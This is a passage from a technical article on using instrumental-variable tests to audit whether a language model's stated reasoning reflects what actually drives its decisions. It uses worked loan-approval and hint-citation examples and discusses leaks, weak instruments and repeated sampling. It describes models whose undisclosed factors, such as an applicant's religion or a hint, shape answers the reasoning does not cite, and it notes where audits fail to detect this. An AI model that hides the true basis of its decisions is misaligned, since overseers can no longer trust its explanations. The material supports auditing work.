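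Finally, the auditor can intervene on the reasoning itself, for example by inserting a sentence that stresses the applicant's income into a random half of the chains and letting the model continue. A gentler version is to cut the reasoning off partway, have the model write several continuations, and pick one at random. Both leave the file unchanged, so the instrument cannot violate exclusion by affecting the answer directly through the prompt. Exclusion can still fail because an inserted sentence may sound more confident than the model's own writing or prompt it to raise other points, and a resampled continuation can differ in every reason it gives. Intervening on the reasoning still looks like the best of the candidates if the auditor can edit the reasoning, which is not possible with many commercial models. However, a planted reason may not have the same effect as one the model came up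 with.

### Assuming what the audit is meant to find out

When the instrument is a change to the prompt, exclusion requires that the change affect the answer only through the stated reasons. But the purpose of the audit is to find out whether this is true of the prompt's contents in general. An auditor therefore has good grounds for assuming exclusion only if they already trust the model on this, in which case they hardly need the test.

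The argument isn't completely circular, because the assumption and the conclusion can concern different parts of the prompt. The auditor assumes that layout affects the answer only through the stated reasons, and uses that assumption to test whether the same is true of religion. There could be grounds for trusting the first claim but not the second. For instance, training might discourage a model from mentioning religion but not from discussing income. But in the geography study, Gemini's explanations never mentioned the order of the place names, so trivial edits can have undisclosed effects too.

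A leak is an effect of the instrument that bypasses the stated reason, and it can bias both the ordinary and the instrumental estimates. In the numerical model, suppose that the layout (*z*) also has a direct effect of 0.20 on the score (*y*), while the true effect of the stated reason (*s*) is still 1.00. Because *z* and *s* have a covariance of 0.5, the leak adds 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the ordinary estimate and 0.20 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40 to the instrumental estimate.

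| Situation | Ordinary estimate | Instrumental estimate | H for 400 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden factor, no leak | 1.30 | 1.00 | 10.3 |
| Hidden factor, leak of 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| No hidden factor, leak of 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.40 | 11.7 |
| Hidden factor, leak of −0.20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 38.4 |

In the second row, the leak completely masks the hidden factor. In the third, there is no hidden factor, but the test rejects even more strongly than in the original example. A leak biases the instrumental estimate more than the ordinary one because the calculation divides the leak by the strength of the instrument. If the layout shifted the reasoning by only 0.25, the same leak would add 0.80 to the instrumental estimate.

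Collecting more files does not help. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) shows that, in a linear model, an instrument whose only fault is a failure of exclusion is undetectable from the data. The example shows why. With the leak, the score is

y = 1.0s + 0.2z + 0.5u + e

Since s = 0.5z + 0.6u + v, we can replace 0.2z with 0.4s − 0.24u − 0.4v. This gives

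y = 1.4s + 0.26u − 0.4v + e

The two equations produce the same score for every file. In the second, however, the layout has no direct effect, the stated reason has a coefficient of 1.40, and the leftover terms are uncorrelated with *s*. An auditor who sees only *y*, *s* and *z* cannot tell whether the model uses a hidden factor and the instrument affects the score directly, or whether neither is true.

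The auditor can at least calculate how large a leak would overturn the result. *Testing Endogeneity with High Dimensional Covariates*, a 2016 paper on testing with invalid instruments, lists several earlier methods for this kind of sensitivity analysis. The simplest approach is to assume a value for the direct effect, subtract it from the scores and run the test again. In the original example, assuming a direct effect of −0.08 lowers H from 10.3 to 3.8, just below the 5% threshold. This direct effect is about a sixth the size of the layout's effect on the score through the stated reason, which is 0.50. Anyone who considers a leak of that size plausible should not accept the rejection as evidence of a hidden factor.

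### Why codes miss part of an edit's effect

A leak can occur even when the explanation discloses everything. Suppose the layout makes the reasoning rely more on income and also raises its reliance on job security by 0.4, and each unit of reliance on job security adds 0.5 to the score. If the auditor codes only income, the layout appears to have a direct effect of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, which is the leak in the table.

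Such side effects are normal in text. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2026) discusses an experiment in which voters rated biographies of political candidates, some of whom had served in the military. The two sample biographies in the paper also differ in education, marital status, family and length. Imai and Nakamura warn that asking a language model to write the biographies doesn't solve this, because changing one concept may also change others that tend to accompany it. An auditor who uses a language model to edit loan files has the same problem.

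Their remedy is to adjust for the other features using the writing model's internal representation of each text. This relies on what they call separability, the ability to change the feature of interest without changing the rest. It also requires an open model to write the texts, but the model under audit can be a different one.

Coding the explanation raises a similar difficulty. *Learning Treatment Representations for Downstream Instrumental Variable Regression* (Lin, Lan and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines what happens when researchers replace complex data, such as a free-text record of a patient's treatment, with a few summary variables. The usual methods keep the features that vary most across the records. If the instrument changed other features, the summary misses them, and the instrument can then affect the outcome through them. In one of the paper's simulations, changes chosen using such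 a summary made outcomes worse.

They suggest building the summary around the instrument. The linear version regresses all the features of the text on the instruments and keeps the combinations that the instruments change. An auditor could do the same by checking what the layout changes in the explanations before deciding what to code. The method needs at least as many instruments as there are separate things they change, so an edit that shifts five reasons needs four more instruments. It also assumes that the instrument affects the outcome only through the full text. That may be reasonable for a patient's record, but for a prompt it is the same doubtful assumption as before. Better coding can therefore fix the leaks that run through the explanation but not those that bypass it.

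Coding every attribute of a text doesn't solve the problem either. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) studies how to estimate the effect of one attribute of a text while holding the rest constant. Any manageable description of the rest leaves something out, which biases the estimate. A richer description predicts the outcome better, but it can also come close to determining the attribute being studied. If explanations that praise an applicant's income almost always praise their job security too, few explanations praise only one of them, and it is hard to separate their effects.

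The robustness value combines the two concerns by dividing the size of the estimated effect by σν. σ measures how badly the description predicts the outcome, and ν rises as the attribute becomes harder to separate from the rest of the text. With an effect of 1.0, a σ of 1 and a ν of 2, the value is 0.5. A higher value means the omitted language would need more explanatory power to reverse the sign of the effect. The measure was developed for ordinary effect estimates, not instrumental ones, but an auditor could use it to compare coding schemes.

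### Checking instruments against each other

If there are more instruments than stated reasons, the auditor can check whether the instruments agree by using the Sargan-Hansen test, also called the overidentification test. The auditor runs two-stage least squares with all the instruments together, then regresses the residuals on the instruments. Valid instruments should not predict the residuals. The test statistic, J, is the number of files multiplied by the R² of the second regression, which is the share of the variance in the residuals that the instruments explain. J follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of instruments minus the number of stated reasons.

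Suppose the auditor adds an employer's letter to a random half of the 400 files, and this shifts the stated reason by 0.5, the same amount as the layout. (The noise in *s* is smaller here, to keep the variance of *s* at 1.) If the layout has a leak of 0.20 and the letter has none, the layout alone gives an estimate of 1.40, the letter alone gives 1.00, and the two together give 1.20. The instruments explain about 1.7% of the variance in the residuals, so J is about 6.8. This is above the threshold of 3.84, so the auditor correctly concludes that something is wrong.

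But if the letter also has a leak of 0.20, both instruments give 1.40 and J is zero. The test checks only whether the estimates match, and here both are wrong by the same amount. This happens whenever the leaks are proportional to how strongly each instrument shifts the stated reason, so a letter with half the effect and half the leak would also pass.

Shared leaks are a serious worry in an audit because every edit to the prompt has the same direct route to the answer. Ten rearrangements of the file could easily agree and all be wrong. Agreement between a prompt edit and an edit to the reasoning would be more convincing, because it would be misleading only if their leaks matched despite taking different routes.

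A rejection is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which instrument is faulty, or whether any is. Imbens points out that valid instruments can disagree simply because effects vary. That could happen here, since the layout and the letter may change the reasoning in different files.

### Predicting the residuals

The Sargan-Hansen test cannot be used with only one instrument, because two-stage least squares then makes the residuals uncorrelated with the instrument whether or not it is valid. *Machine-Learning-Powered Specification Testing in Linear Instrumental Variable Models* (Scheidegger, Londschien and Bühlmann, 2026) avoids this problem with a stronger assumption, that the average error is zero at every value of the instrument. This rules out curved as well as straight-line relationships between the instrument and the error.

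One test of an instrument divides the data into two parts. In the first, the researcher runs two-stage least squares and trains a machine-learning model, such as a random forest, to predict the residuals from the instruments. In the second, the researcher runs two-stage least squares again and checks whether the trained model predicts the new residuals better than chance. If it does, something is wrong with the instrument or with the assumption that the stated reason has a linear effect. The split is necessary because a flexible model can always find patterns in the data it was trained on. Free software for the test is available in R and Python.

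In simulations with one or two instruments, the test's false alarm rate was close to the intended 5%. With many instruments the rate was too high, although a more cautious version of the test avoided this. No method was best at detecting every kind of fault. Scheidegger and colleagues explain that, with a single instrument, the test cannot detect a leak that is linear in the instrument if the instrument's effect on the explanatory variable is also linear. The numerical model meets all of these conditions, so the test cannot detect the leak there.

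An instrument with only two values, like the layout, is even worse. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the test has no curve to detect and can work only through other variables in the regression, for example if the leak is larger for older applicants but the effect on the reasoning is not. In data on education and wages, where the instrument was whether a person grew up near a four-year college, the main version of the test did not reject the standard regression. It did reject it once the researchers dropped the square of work experience from the controls. This was useful information about the controls, but it does not show whether living near a college affects wages in other ways.

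An auditor using this test should therefore choose an instrument with several values. Suppose the loan files carry one of ten randomly chosen loan amounts, and the reasoning contains steadily more discussion of affordability as the amount rises. If the score drops sharply above one particular amount, the residuals will show a pattern that the test can detect. The test will still miss a leak that grows at the same steady rate as the discussion.

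### FACT-E's injected errors

Among existing work on chains of thought, *FACT-E* comes closest to using an instrument in this way. Sun and colleagues wanted to correct for a model's tendency to approve of its own reasoning. They cut a chain of thought after one of its steps and have the model write a new continuation containing one of five types of planted error, such as a wrong arithmetic operation, a swapped concept or a contradiction of the premises. The model then compares the original continuation with the corrupted one. The chain's score for internal faithfulness is the share of these comparisons that the original wins, across cuts and types of error. They multiply this by a second score, which measures the model's confidence that the chain leads to the correct answer.

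The method is fairly good at choosing between chains. Sun and colleagues compared it with five alternatives, using four models on two sets of maths problems and one of common-sense questions. The full version came first or second in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On the harder maths problems, picking chains this way raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 78.7% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting to 86.6%. On the easier ones, it lowered the model's accuracy slightly, from 92.4% to 91.8%. Putting five of the selected chains in the prompt as examples also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on the common-sense questions from 49.6% to 63.4%.

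The errors are still not an instrument in the econometric sense. *FACT-E* computes an experimental contrast and has no first stage, meaning it does not estimate how much the errors shift a measured explanatory variable.

Sun and colleagues do not test exclusion either. They say the errors influence both the chain and the judge's evaluation of it, so the verdict could change for reasons other than broken logic, for instance because the corrupted text reads badly. Using the same model and the same opening steps for both versions should reduce this problem, but it is unknown by how much. Their formula for the effect of an error also seems inconsistent with exclusion. Read literally, it holds the chain and the evaluation fixed while the error changes. If errors affected the verdict only through those two, the formula would always give zero.

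A more basic difference is that *FACT-E* measures the quality of a reasoning chain. The explanation that attributes a loan rejection to the debt ratio could score very well, because a version with a planted arithmetic mistake would look worse beside it. It would score just as well if the applicant's religion had determined the decision. The score for reaching the correct answer doesn't help either, because a borderline loan application may have no correct answer.

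Planted errors could still serve as an instrument in a different study. The auditor would need to measure how much each error changed a coded reason and how much it changed the model's own decision about the loan. *FACT-E* records neither, because its outcome is a judge's preference between two pieces of reasoning.

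## How weak instruments and small samples limit the test

A valid instrument is of little use if it is weak, meaning that it barely shifts the stated reason. If moving the income details to the top of a loan file hardly changes how much the reasoning relies on income, the auditor has almost nothing to compare. The first-stage F measures strength by combining the number of files with *r*, the correlation between the instrument and the stated reason. With one instrument, F is the squared ratio of the first-stage coefficient to its standard error. In the numerical model, where *r* is 0.5, F is about 133 for 400 files.

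### What a weak instrument does to the estimates

If the layout had no effect on the reasoning, the first stage would reflect only chance differences in the hidden factor between files with income at the top and the rest, which occur even when the layout is random. Ordinary regression uses the same mixture of hidden factor and noise, so the instrumental estimate would centre on the ordinary estimate of 1.30 instead of the true 1.00. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (Angrist and Kolesár, 2021) proves this for the median estimate. The typical gap between the two estimates is then zero, so the endogeneity test cannot reliably detect the bias in the ordinary estimate.

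With a single instrument, this bias shrinks quickly as the instrument gets stronger. Under Angrist and Kolesár's formula, the worst-case bias is about 41% of the bias in ordinary regression when F averages 2, 5% when it averages 5 and 0.3% when it averages 10.

Many weak instruments are more dangerous. A study of schooling and earnings used men's quarter of birth as an instrument, because school-leaving laws kept those born later in the year in school slightly longer. Some versions combined birth quarter with other variables to make 180 instruments. Angrist and Kolesár recount that other economists later replaced the birth quarters with random ones and got much the same estimates and standard errors. *Instrumental Variables Regression with Weak Instruments* reports that a year of schooling raises earnings by 8% to 10% when estimated with more reliable methods, while the estimates with many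 instruments approach the 6% from ordinary regression.

An auditor could easily use too many weak instruments, because prompt edits and sampling seeds are quick to generate. Suppose 50 edits together explain 11% of the variation in the stated reason across 400 files. Two-stage least squares would then give an estimate of about 1.17, and H would be about 1.7. A single instrument that explained the same 11% would give an estimate of about 1.00 and an H of 3.9. *A specification test for the strength of instrumental variables* (2023) shows that, with enough weak instruments, the gap between the ordinary and two-stage least squares estimates disappears.

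The standard errors can also mislead. With one weak instrument, the standard error usually grows enough for the auditor to notice a problem, but with many it stays small even though the estimate is wrong. Keane and Neal (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments*, find that in published economics papers, instrumental estimates that are close to the ordinary ones and look statistically significant often lose their significance under a more robust test. An auditor should therefore not be too reassured when a precise-looking instrumental estimate agrees with the ordinary regression.

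A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from any leak. If the layout shifts the stated reason by only 0.05, a direct effect of the layout on the score of just 0.02 biases the estimate by 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) shows that leaks also distort the power of tests based on two-stage least squares, unless the instruments are much stronger than the leaks.

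Collecting more files makes this worse. With an instrument that weak, the auditor might need 40,000 files to detect the hidden factor in the numerical model. If there were no hidden factor, the leak of 0.02 would produce an H of about 16 in those files, a highly significant false alarm. If there were one, the same leak would reduce H from 7.8 to about 0.8, and the test would miss it. It is hard to rule out a direct effect of 0.02 from a prompt edit.

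### False alarms and missed cases in small samples

The usual 5% threshold for H comes from large-sample theory. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour analyze the test in samples of any size, including when the instruments are weak or irrelevant. They assume the shape of the error distribution is known, but not its scale. Under that assumption, the distribution of the test statistic without endogeneity does not depend on the unknown strength of the instruments.

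In their simulations, each sample had 50 observations and two explanatory variables that might be endogenous. The table shows how often two versions of the test rejected at the 5% level with five instruments and normally distributed errors. The regression form adds the first-stage residuals to the ordinary regression. The last column shows results for Hausman's original formula with a correction that is explained below.

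| Situation | Regression form | Hausman's original | Original, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endogeneity, irrelevant instruments | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| No endogeneity, strong instruments | 4.9% | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Endogeneity, irrelevant instruments | 5.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Endogeneity 20 times as large, irrelevant instruments | 4.6% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Endogeneity, strong instruments | 61.4% | 23.4% | 63.9% |

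The first two rows show that weak instruments do not cause false alarms here, but the next two show that they reduce the test's power to detect endogeneity. When the instruments do not shift the explanatory variables at all, the data cannot identify the effects of those variables, and the test rejects about 5% of the time however severe the endogeneity is.

An auditor who tests two stated reasons together also needs a strong instrument for the one that the hidden influence affects more. In the simulations, this was the first variable. The regression form of the test rejected 57.7% of the time when only the first variable had a strong instrument, and 11.6% of the time when only the second did.

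Hausman's original formula does much worse than the regression form in samples this small, because its usual threshold is too high for them. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour correct this with a Monte Carlo test, which replaces the threshold from the textbook with one simulated for the data at hand. For the loan audit, it would work as follows:

1. Compute H from the real scores.
2. Keep the real stated reasons and layouts, but replace the scores with random errors drawn from the assumed distribution, and compute H again.
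3. Repeat the second step until there are, say, 199 simulated values.
4. Add 1 to the number of simulated values that are at least as large as the real H, and divide by 200. The result is the p-value.

If six simulated values are at least as large as the real H, the p-value is 7 ÷ 200, or 3.5%. The simulation can leave out the effect of the stated reason because adding any multiple of *s* to the scores changes both estimates equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The scale of the errors also cancels out.

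The correction nearly triples the original test's rejection rate in the last row of the table, but it does not help when the instruments are irrelevant. It also requires the auditor to simulate errors that resemble the real ones. This is reasonable for a continuous score with one answer per file, but harder for approve-or-reject decisions, where the spread of the errors depends on each file's unknown chance of approval.

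Two of Doko Tchatoka and Dufour's examples with real data show how little a non-rejection can mean. In the first, they use data from 150 countries to test whether trade is endogenous in a regression of income per person on trade, with geography as the instrument. The first-stage F is about 13. The ordinary estimate is 0.28 and the instrumental one is 2.03, about seven times as large. Yet Hausman's original formula gives a p-value of 12%, and the Monte Carlo version still gives 6%. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour take this as evidence of endogeneity, but an auditor who had committed to a 5% threshold would have to report a non-rejection.

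The second example is the schooling study, with 329,509 men and 40 instruments. The estimates are 0.07 and 0.08, and most of the p-values are around 24%. Even with this large a sample, the results don't show whether schooling is exogenous or the instruments are too weak to detect endogeneity. Doko Tchatoka and Dufour consider the second explanation highly plausible.

### How many files the test needs

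Power is the probability that a test rejects when there is something to find. In the numerical model, the gap is 0.30 and the variance of the scores around the ordinary regression line is 1.16. The H to expect is therefore about 0.30² ÷ 1.16, or 0.078, times the first-stage F. For 80% power at the 5% level, that expected value has to reach 7.85, which is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. This requires an F of about 101. Since F is roughly the number of files divided by (1/r² − 1), the number of files needed is

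n ≈ 101 × (1/r² − 1)

| Correlation of instrument and stated reason | Files for 80% power | First-stage F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | about 100 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.05 | 40,000 | about 100 |

The worked example with 400 files had about 90% power, so the test would still miss the hidden factor in about one audit out of ten. Power falls to 50% with an F of 50 and to about 14% with an F of 10.

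These numbers depend on how strongly the hidden factor affects the score. If the effect were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the test would need an F of about 360, which takes about 1,100 files even at a correlation of 0.5. An auditor who tests many stated reasons and corrects for the number of tests needs even more files.

The auditor should therefore estimate *r* in a pilot before running the full audit. A correlation of 0.5 means that the layout alone explains a quarter of the variation in the stated reason, which seems optimistic for an edit meant to be too trivial to affect the score directly. A more forceful edit would be a stronger instrument, but it would also be more likely to affect the score directly.

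### Thresholds for the first-stage F

The most common rule of thumb in economics is that an instrument is strong enough if F exceeds 10. This rule is for a different test, the t-test of whether the instrumental estimate differs from zero (or some other value). That test divides the estimate by its standard error and usually rejects if the result is beyond ±1.96.

*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022) shows that this rule is too lax. A t-test that wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, whatever the instrument's strength and the degree of endogeneity, requires an F above 104.7. An analyst who keeps the threshold of 10 has to replace the critical value of 1.96 with 3.43. Lee and colleagues re-examined 57 papers from the same journal, and at least half of the results that had passed the conventional test became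 insignificant under either correction. They also propose a procedure called tF, in which the critical value falls gradually as F rises. Almost four-fifths of the results remain significant under tF.

Angrist and Kolesár think this is too pessimistic for studies with a single instrument. The worst case arises only if the errors in the two stages are almost perfectly correlated. If the correlation is below 0.565 in absolute value, the ordinary t-test does not over-reject at any F. If it is below 0.76, the test rejects a true hypothesis at most 10% of the time. The estimated correlation was at most 0.47 in three well-known studies they re-examined.

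In the numerical model the correlation is 0.31, so the lenient view applies, but it may not apply to every language model. Angrist and Kolesár argue that the correlation is usually modest in economics partly because any one variable explains little of the outcome. A stated reason might explain most of a model's score, particularly if the model chooses an answer first and then writes reasons to match. If that initial choice accounted for 80% of the unexplained variation in both the reason and the score, the correlation would be 0.8. An auditor who suspects this should use the stricter standard.

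The threshold of 104.7 and the F of 101 in the power calculation are close only by coincidence. The threshold protects the t-test from false positives, while an F of 101 gives the endogeneity test a good chance of finding a hidden factor of one particular size. An auditor could meet the threshold from Lee and colleagues and still have little power to detect a smaller hidden factor.

Trying several instruments on the same files and keeping whichever has an F above 10 is also a mistake. A weak instrument tends to pass this screen when it happens to be correlated with the hidden factor, which is when its estimate is most biased. Angrist and Kolesár find that checking only the sign of the first stage is better, and roughly halves the median bias. The auditor could write down in advance that putting income first should increase reliance on income, and discard the instrument only if the estimated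 effect goes the other way. Choosing the instrument in a pilot and running the audit on fresh files also avoids the problem.

### The Anderson-Rubin test

The Anderson-Rubin test remains reliable with a weak instrument because it never divides by the first-stage effect. The auditor picks a value for the stated reason's effect, subtracts that value times *s* from each score, and checks whether the layout predicts the remainder. If the value is right and the instrument is valid, the layout should not predict it. To test whether the stated reason has no effect, the auditor subtracts nothing and regresses the score on the layout.

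The values that the test does not reject form a confidence interval. In the numerical model with 400 files, this interval runs from about 0.77 to 1.21, almost the same as the conventional interval of 0.78 to 1.22. If F is below about 4, the 95% interval is infinitely long, which accurately reflects how little the auditor can learn from such an instrument.

The Anderson-Rubin test does not test for endogeneity. Suppose the true effect of the stated reason is 1.00. The test should accept that value whether or not there is a hidden factor, because the layout is random and so unrelated to that factor. It should also reject an effect of zero in both cases.

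An auditor could test the ordinary estimate, 1.30, and treat a rejection as evidence of a hidden factor. This is close to a Durbin-Wu-Hausman test, but it treats 1.30 as fixed even though that number is estimated from the same files. In the example, the statistic is 7.9 instead of 10.3, so the auditor loses power for no benefit.

The test is still worth running because it can help reveal a prior leaning. If it rejects exogeneity but the Anderson-Rubin test detects no effect of the stated reason, the two results together suggest that the model is rationalizing, though either result alone is much less informative.

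Economists disagree about whether to use the Anderson-Rubin test by default. Keane and Neal recommend it over the t-test even when the instrument is strong. Angrist and Kolesár point out that it makes confidence intervals longer, by 15% to 32% when F is 16 and by 9% to 18% when F is 25. With one instrument, the longer intervals seem worth accepting for an auditor whose findings somebody will probably contest.

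### Repeated answers to one prompt

It is cheap to ask a model the same question many times, but the answers all concern the same loan file, so they are not independent cases. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on survey samples in 1965. For *m* answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between answers to the same prompt, it is

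design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. With 50 prompts, 20 answers to each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 95 independent ones. Collecting 1,000 answers to each prompt would raise this only to about 100, because the answers to one prompt can't be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent answers.

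Correlations this high occur in practice. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven open models each judged ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On a set where half of the answers were correct, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Correlations can be lower for open-ended questions. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four commercial models questions such as who the best estate agent in a city was, and recorded whether they named a person. The correlation was 0.258, which gave 2,400 answers an effective sample size of 407.

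Ignoring the correlation among answers to the same prompt makes the test raise too many false alarms. Suppose all 20 answers to each prompt use the same layout. An auditor who treats the 1,000 answers as independent will calculate an F of about 330 when it is really about 32. The standard errors will be about three times too small, and the test will raise a false alarm roughly half the time when there is no hidden factor. When calculated correctly, the test has only about 35% power to detect the hidden factor in the numerical model.

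Such errors are common in evaluations of language models. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that standard errors on one reading-comprehension test tripled after he allowed for questions that shared a passage. The auditor should use clustered standard errors, which allow answers to the same prompt to be correlated, for both the first-stage F and the endogeneity test. Lee and colleagues' thresholds still apply if the F is computed with clustered standard errors.

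An auditor can also redraw the sample at random many times and see how much the estimate varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws whole questions, keeping all the variants of a question together. An auditor would likewise redraw whole loan files.

For a fixed budget, more files are nearly always better than more answers. With a correlation of 0.5, matching 300 independent files takes 180 files with five answers each, or about 160 files with 20 answers each. The second design needs more than three times as many answers to save about 20 files.

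Repeated answers are more useful if the auditor runs every file in both layouts. Anything constant about a file then affects both layouts equally, so it adds no noise to the instrumental estimate. But the ordinary regression still compares different files, and its precision still depends on the number of files.

### Yes-or-no answers

A decision to approve or reject carries less information than a score. If the lender's model in the numerical example approved every file with an above-average score and rejected the rest, the test would need roughly 700 files for 80% power instead of 300.

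Averaging several answers per file recovers some of the loss. Miller considers a case where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and averaging four reduces it by half. More answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from differences between the questions.

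If the model gives its answer in a single token, the auditor may be able to use the probability of "approve" as the outcome. Miller recommends this for tests without a chain of thought. An auditor could adapt it to tests with one by holding each chain fixed and reading the probability where the answer begins. This removes the noise from sampling the final answer but keeps the variation in the reasoning. It will not help much if the decision already appears in the reasoning, since the probability will then be close to 0 or 1.

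Yes-or-no outcomes do have the advantage that an effect on a probability has natural limits. Angrist and Kolesár use such limits to bound the correlation between the errors in the two stages. In the invented loan records, the approval rate was 70% when the explanation did not cite debt, and the ordinary estimate was −32.5 points. If citing debt cannot raise the chance of approval or lower it by more than 70 points, the correlation is at most about 0.37, which is low enough for the ordinary t-test to be reliable with a single weak instrument.

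The usual thresholds for F assume a linear model, but some auditors will prefer a model designed for yes-or-no outcomes, such as a probit. *Weak Identification in Discrete Choice Models* (2020) proposes a separate test of instrument strength for such models. The test is conservative in small samples but gains power as the sample grows.

The effective sample size is also less exact here. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using it in the usual formula for yes-or-no counts gives only a rough approximation, and recommends modelling the variation between prompts directly.

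### Deterministic decoding

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, a method known as greedy decoding. This removes noise from an audit's repeated answers, but it also makes them near copies of each other. Their correlation approaches 1, so 20 answers provide little more information than one.

Setting the temperature to 0 can even increase the variance between questions, which resampling cannot reduce. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and temperature 0 triples this variance by rounding each chance to whichever is nearer. In a loan audit, the same rounding would turn a 55% chance of approval into a certain approval and a 45% chance into a certain rejection. A hidden factor that raised a file's chance from 60% to 90% would then have no visible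 effect, while one that raised it from 49% to 51% would appear to decide the case.

Greedy decoding also rules out two methods from earlier sections. The sampling seed cannot be an instrument because the model makes no random draws, and the auditor cannot compare the slopes within and across files because there is no variation within a file.

Greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that greedy outputs changed with the type and number of processors and the number of requests handled at once. Rounding error causes these changes, and higher numerical precision nearly eliminated them. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the effect on individual token probabilities was negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline files are the most affected. If the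 auditor runs all the files with one layout on one day and the rest the next, a change in the provider's hardware could look like an effect of the layout. Running the files in random order prevents this.

*M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models do not accept a temperature of 0. Where there is a choice, the auditor should use the lender's temperature, so that the test is run on the same system that makes the decisions.

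## Testing whether the disclosed reasoning carries the whole effect

The tests so far assume that the instrument affects the answer only through the stated reason. When the instrument is a change to the prompt, whether this assumption holds is close to what the auditor wants to find out. *Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2026) shows how to test the assumption instead.

They start from an input, D, that the researcher randomizes. Suppose D is 1 if the prompt contains a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and 0 if it doesn't. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the model's answer matches the hint. The mediator, M, is a step through which the hint might affect the answer. Here it is 1 if the reasoning cites the hint as something that influenced the answer. Full mediation is the hypothesis that the hint affects the answer only through M. If Y(d, m) is the answer the model would give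 with D set to d and M set to m, then full mediation means that

Y(0, m) = Y(1, m) for every m

Kwon and Roth call this the sharp null of full mediation. It is "sharp" because it applies to every case, not just the average, so it is false even if the hint has opposite effects in different cases that cancel out.

If D is random and the null is true, D is a valid instrument for the effect of M on Y, because it affects Y only through M. Any test that can detect an invalid instrument can therefore also show that M does not carry the whole effect. The auditor no longer has to assume exclusion, but does have to suspect a particular factor and be able to vary it, two requirements that the Durbin-Wu-Hausman test is meant to avoid.

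### Two inequalities for a yes-or-no mediator

The test relies on two of the conditions for a valid instrument, independence and monotonicity. Independence holds if the auditor chooses at random which questions get the hint. Monotonicity here means that adding the hint never makes the reasoning stop citing it. This holds automatically, since a model can hardly cite a hint that isn't in the prompt.

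Suppose the auditor finds the following, where a case is a question together with the random draws the model makes in answering it:

| | Without the hint | With the hint | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the hint and cites it | 0% | 20% | +20 |
| Matches without citing | 10% | 30% | +20 |
| Cites without matching | 0% | 5% | +5 |
| Neither | 90% | 45% | −45 |

When the prompt includes the hint, the reasoning cites it in 25% of cases. These cases are the new citers, because their reasoning would not have cited the hint if the prompt had left it out. The other 75% are never-citers, whose reasoning does not cite the hint either way.

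Now suppose that full mediation is true, and consider the cases that match without citing. M is 0 for a never-citer with or without the hint, so its answer must also be the same. It belongs to this group both times or neither time. A new citer may belong to the group when there is no hint, but it leaves once its reasoning cites the hint. Adding the hint can therefore shrink the group but never enlarge it. The same argument applies to the cases that do neither, and it runs in reverse for the cases that cite the hint. For y = 0 and y = 1, this gives

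P(Y = y, M = 0 | D = 0) ≥ P(Y = y, M = 0 | D = 1)

P(Y = y, M = 1 | D = 1) ≥ P(Y = y, M = 1 | D = 0)

If the hint is a valid instrument, adding it cannot raise the share of cases that give a particular answer without citing the hint, and cannot lower the share that give that answer and cite it. According to *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), Balke and Pearl first observed that validity implies these inequalities, and Kitagawa proved in 2015 that no other test can extract more information from the same data under the same assumptions.

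In the table, matching without citing rises from 10% to 30%, which full mediation forbids. Only never-citers whose answer changed because of the hint can account for the extra 20 points. Since never-citers make up 75% of cases, the hint changed the answer in at least 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 27%, of them. In symbols, the share of never-citers affected is at least

[P(Y = 1, M = 0 | D = 1) − P(Y = 1, M = 0 | D = 0)] ÷ P(M = 0 | D = 1)

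The true figure could be higher. If the 10% of cases that match without the hint were all new citers, no never-citer would have matched without it, and the hint would have changed 40% of the never-citers' answers (0.30 ÷ 0.75).

Monotonicity is not essential to this result. Pearl (1995), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, derives a condition that does without it:

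P(Y = 0, M = 0 | D = 0) + P(Y = 1, M = 0 | D = 1) ≤ 1

Here the sum is 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. Without the hint, 90% of cases neither match nor cite it, and with the hint, 30% match it without citing it. These two groups must overlap in at least 20% of cases. In those cases, the answer changed although the reasoning never cited the hint. Pearl notes that if D is properly random, a violation can only mean that D has a direct effect.

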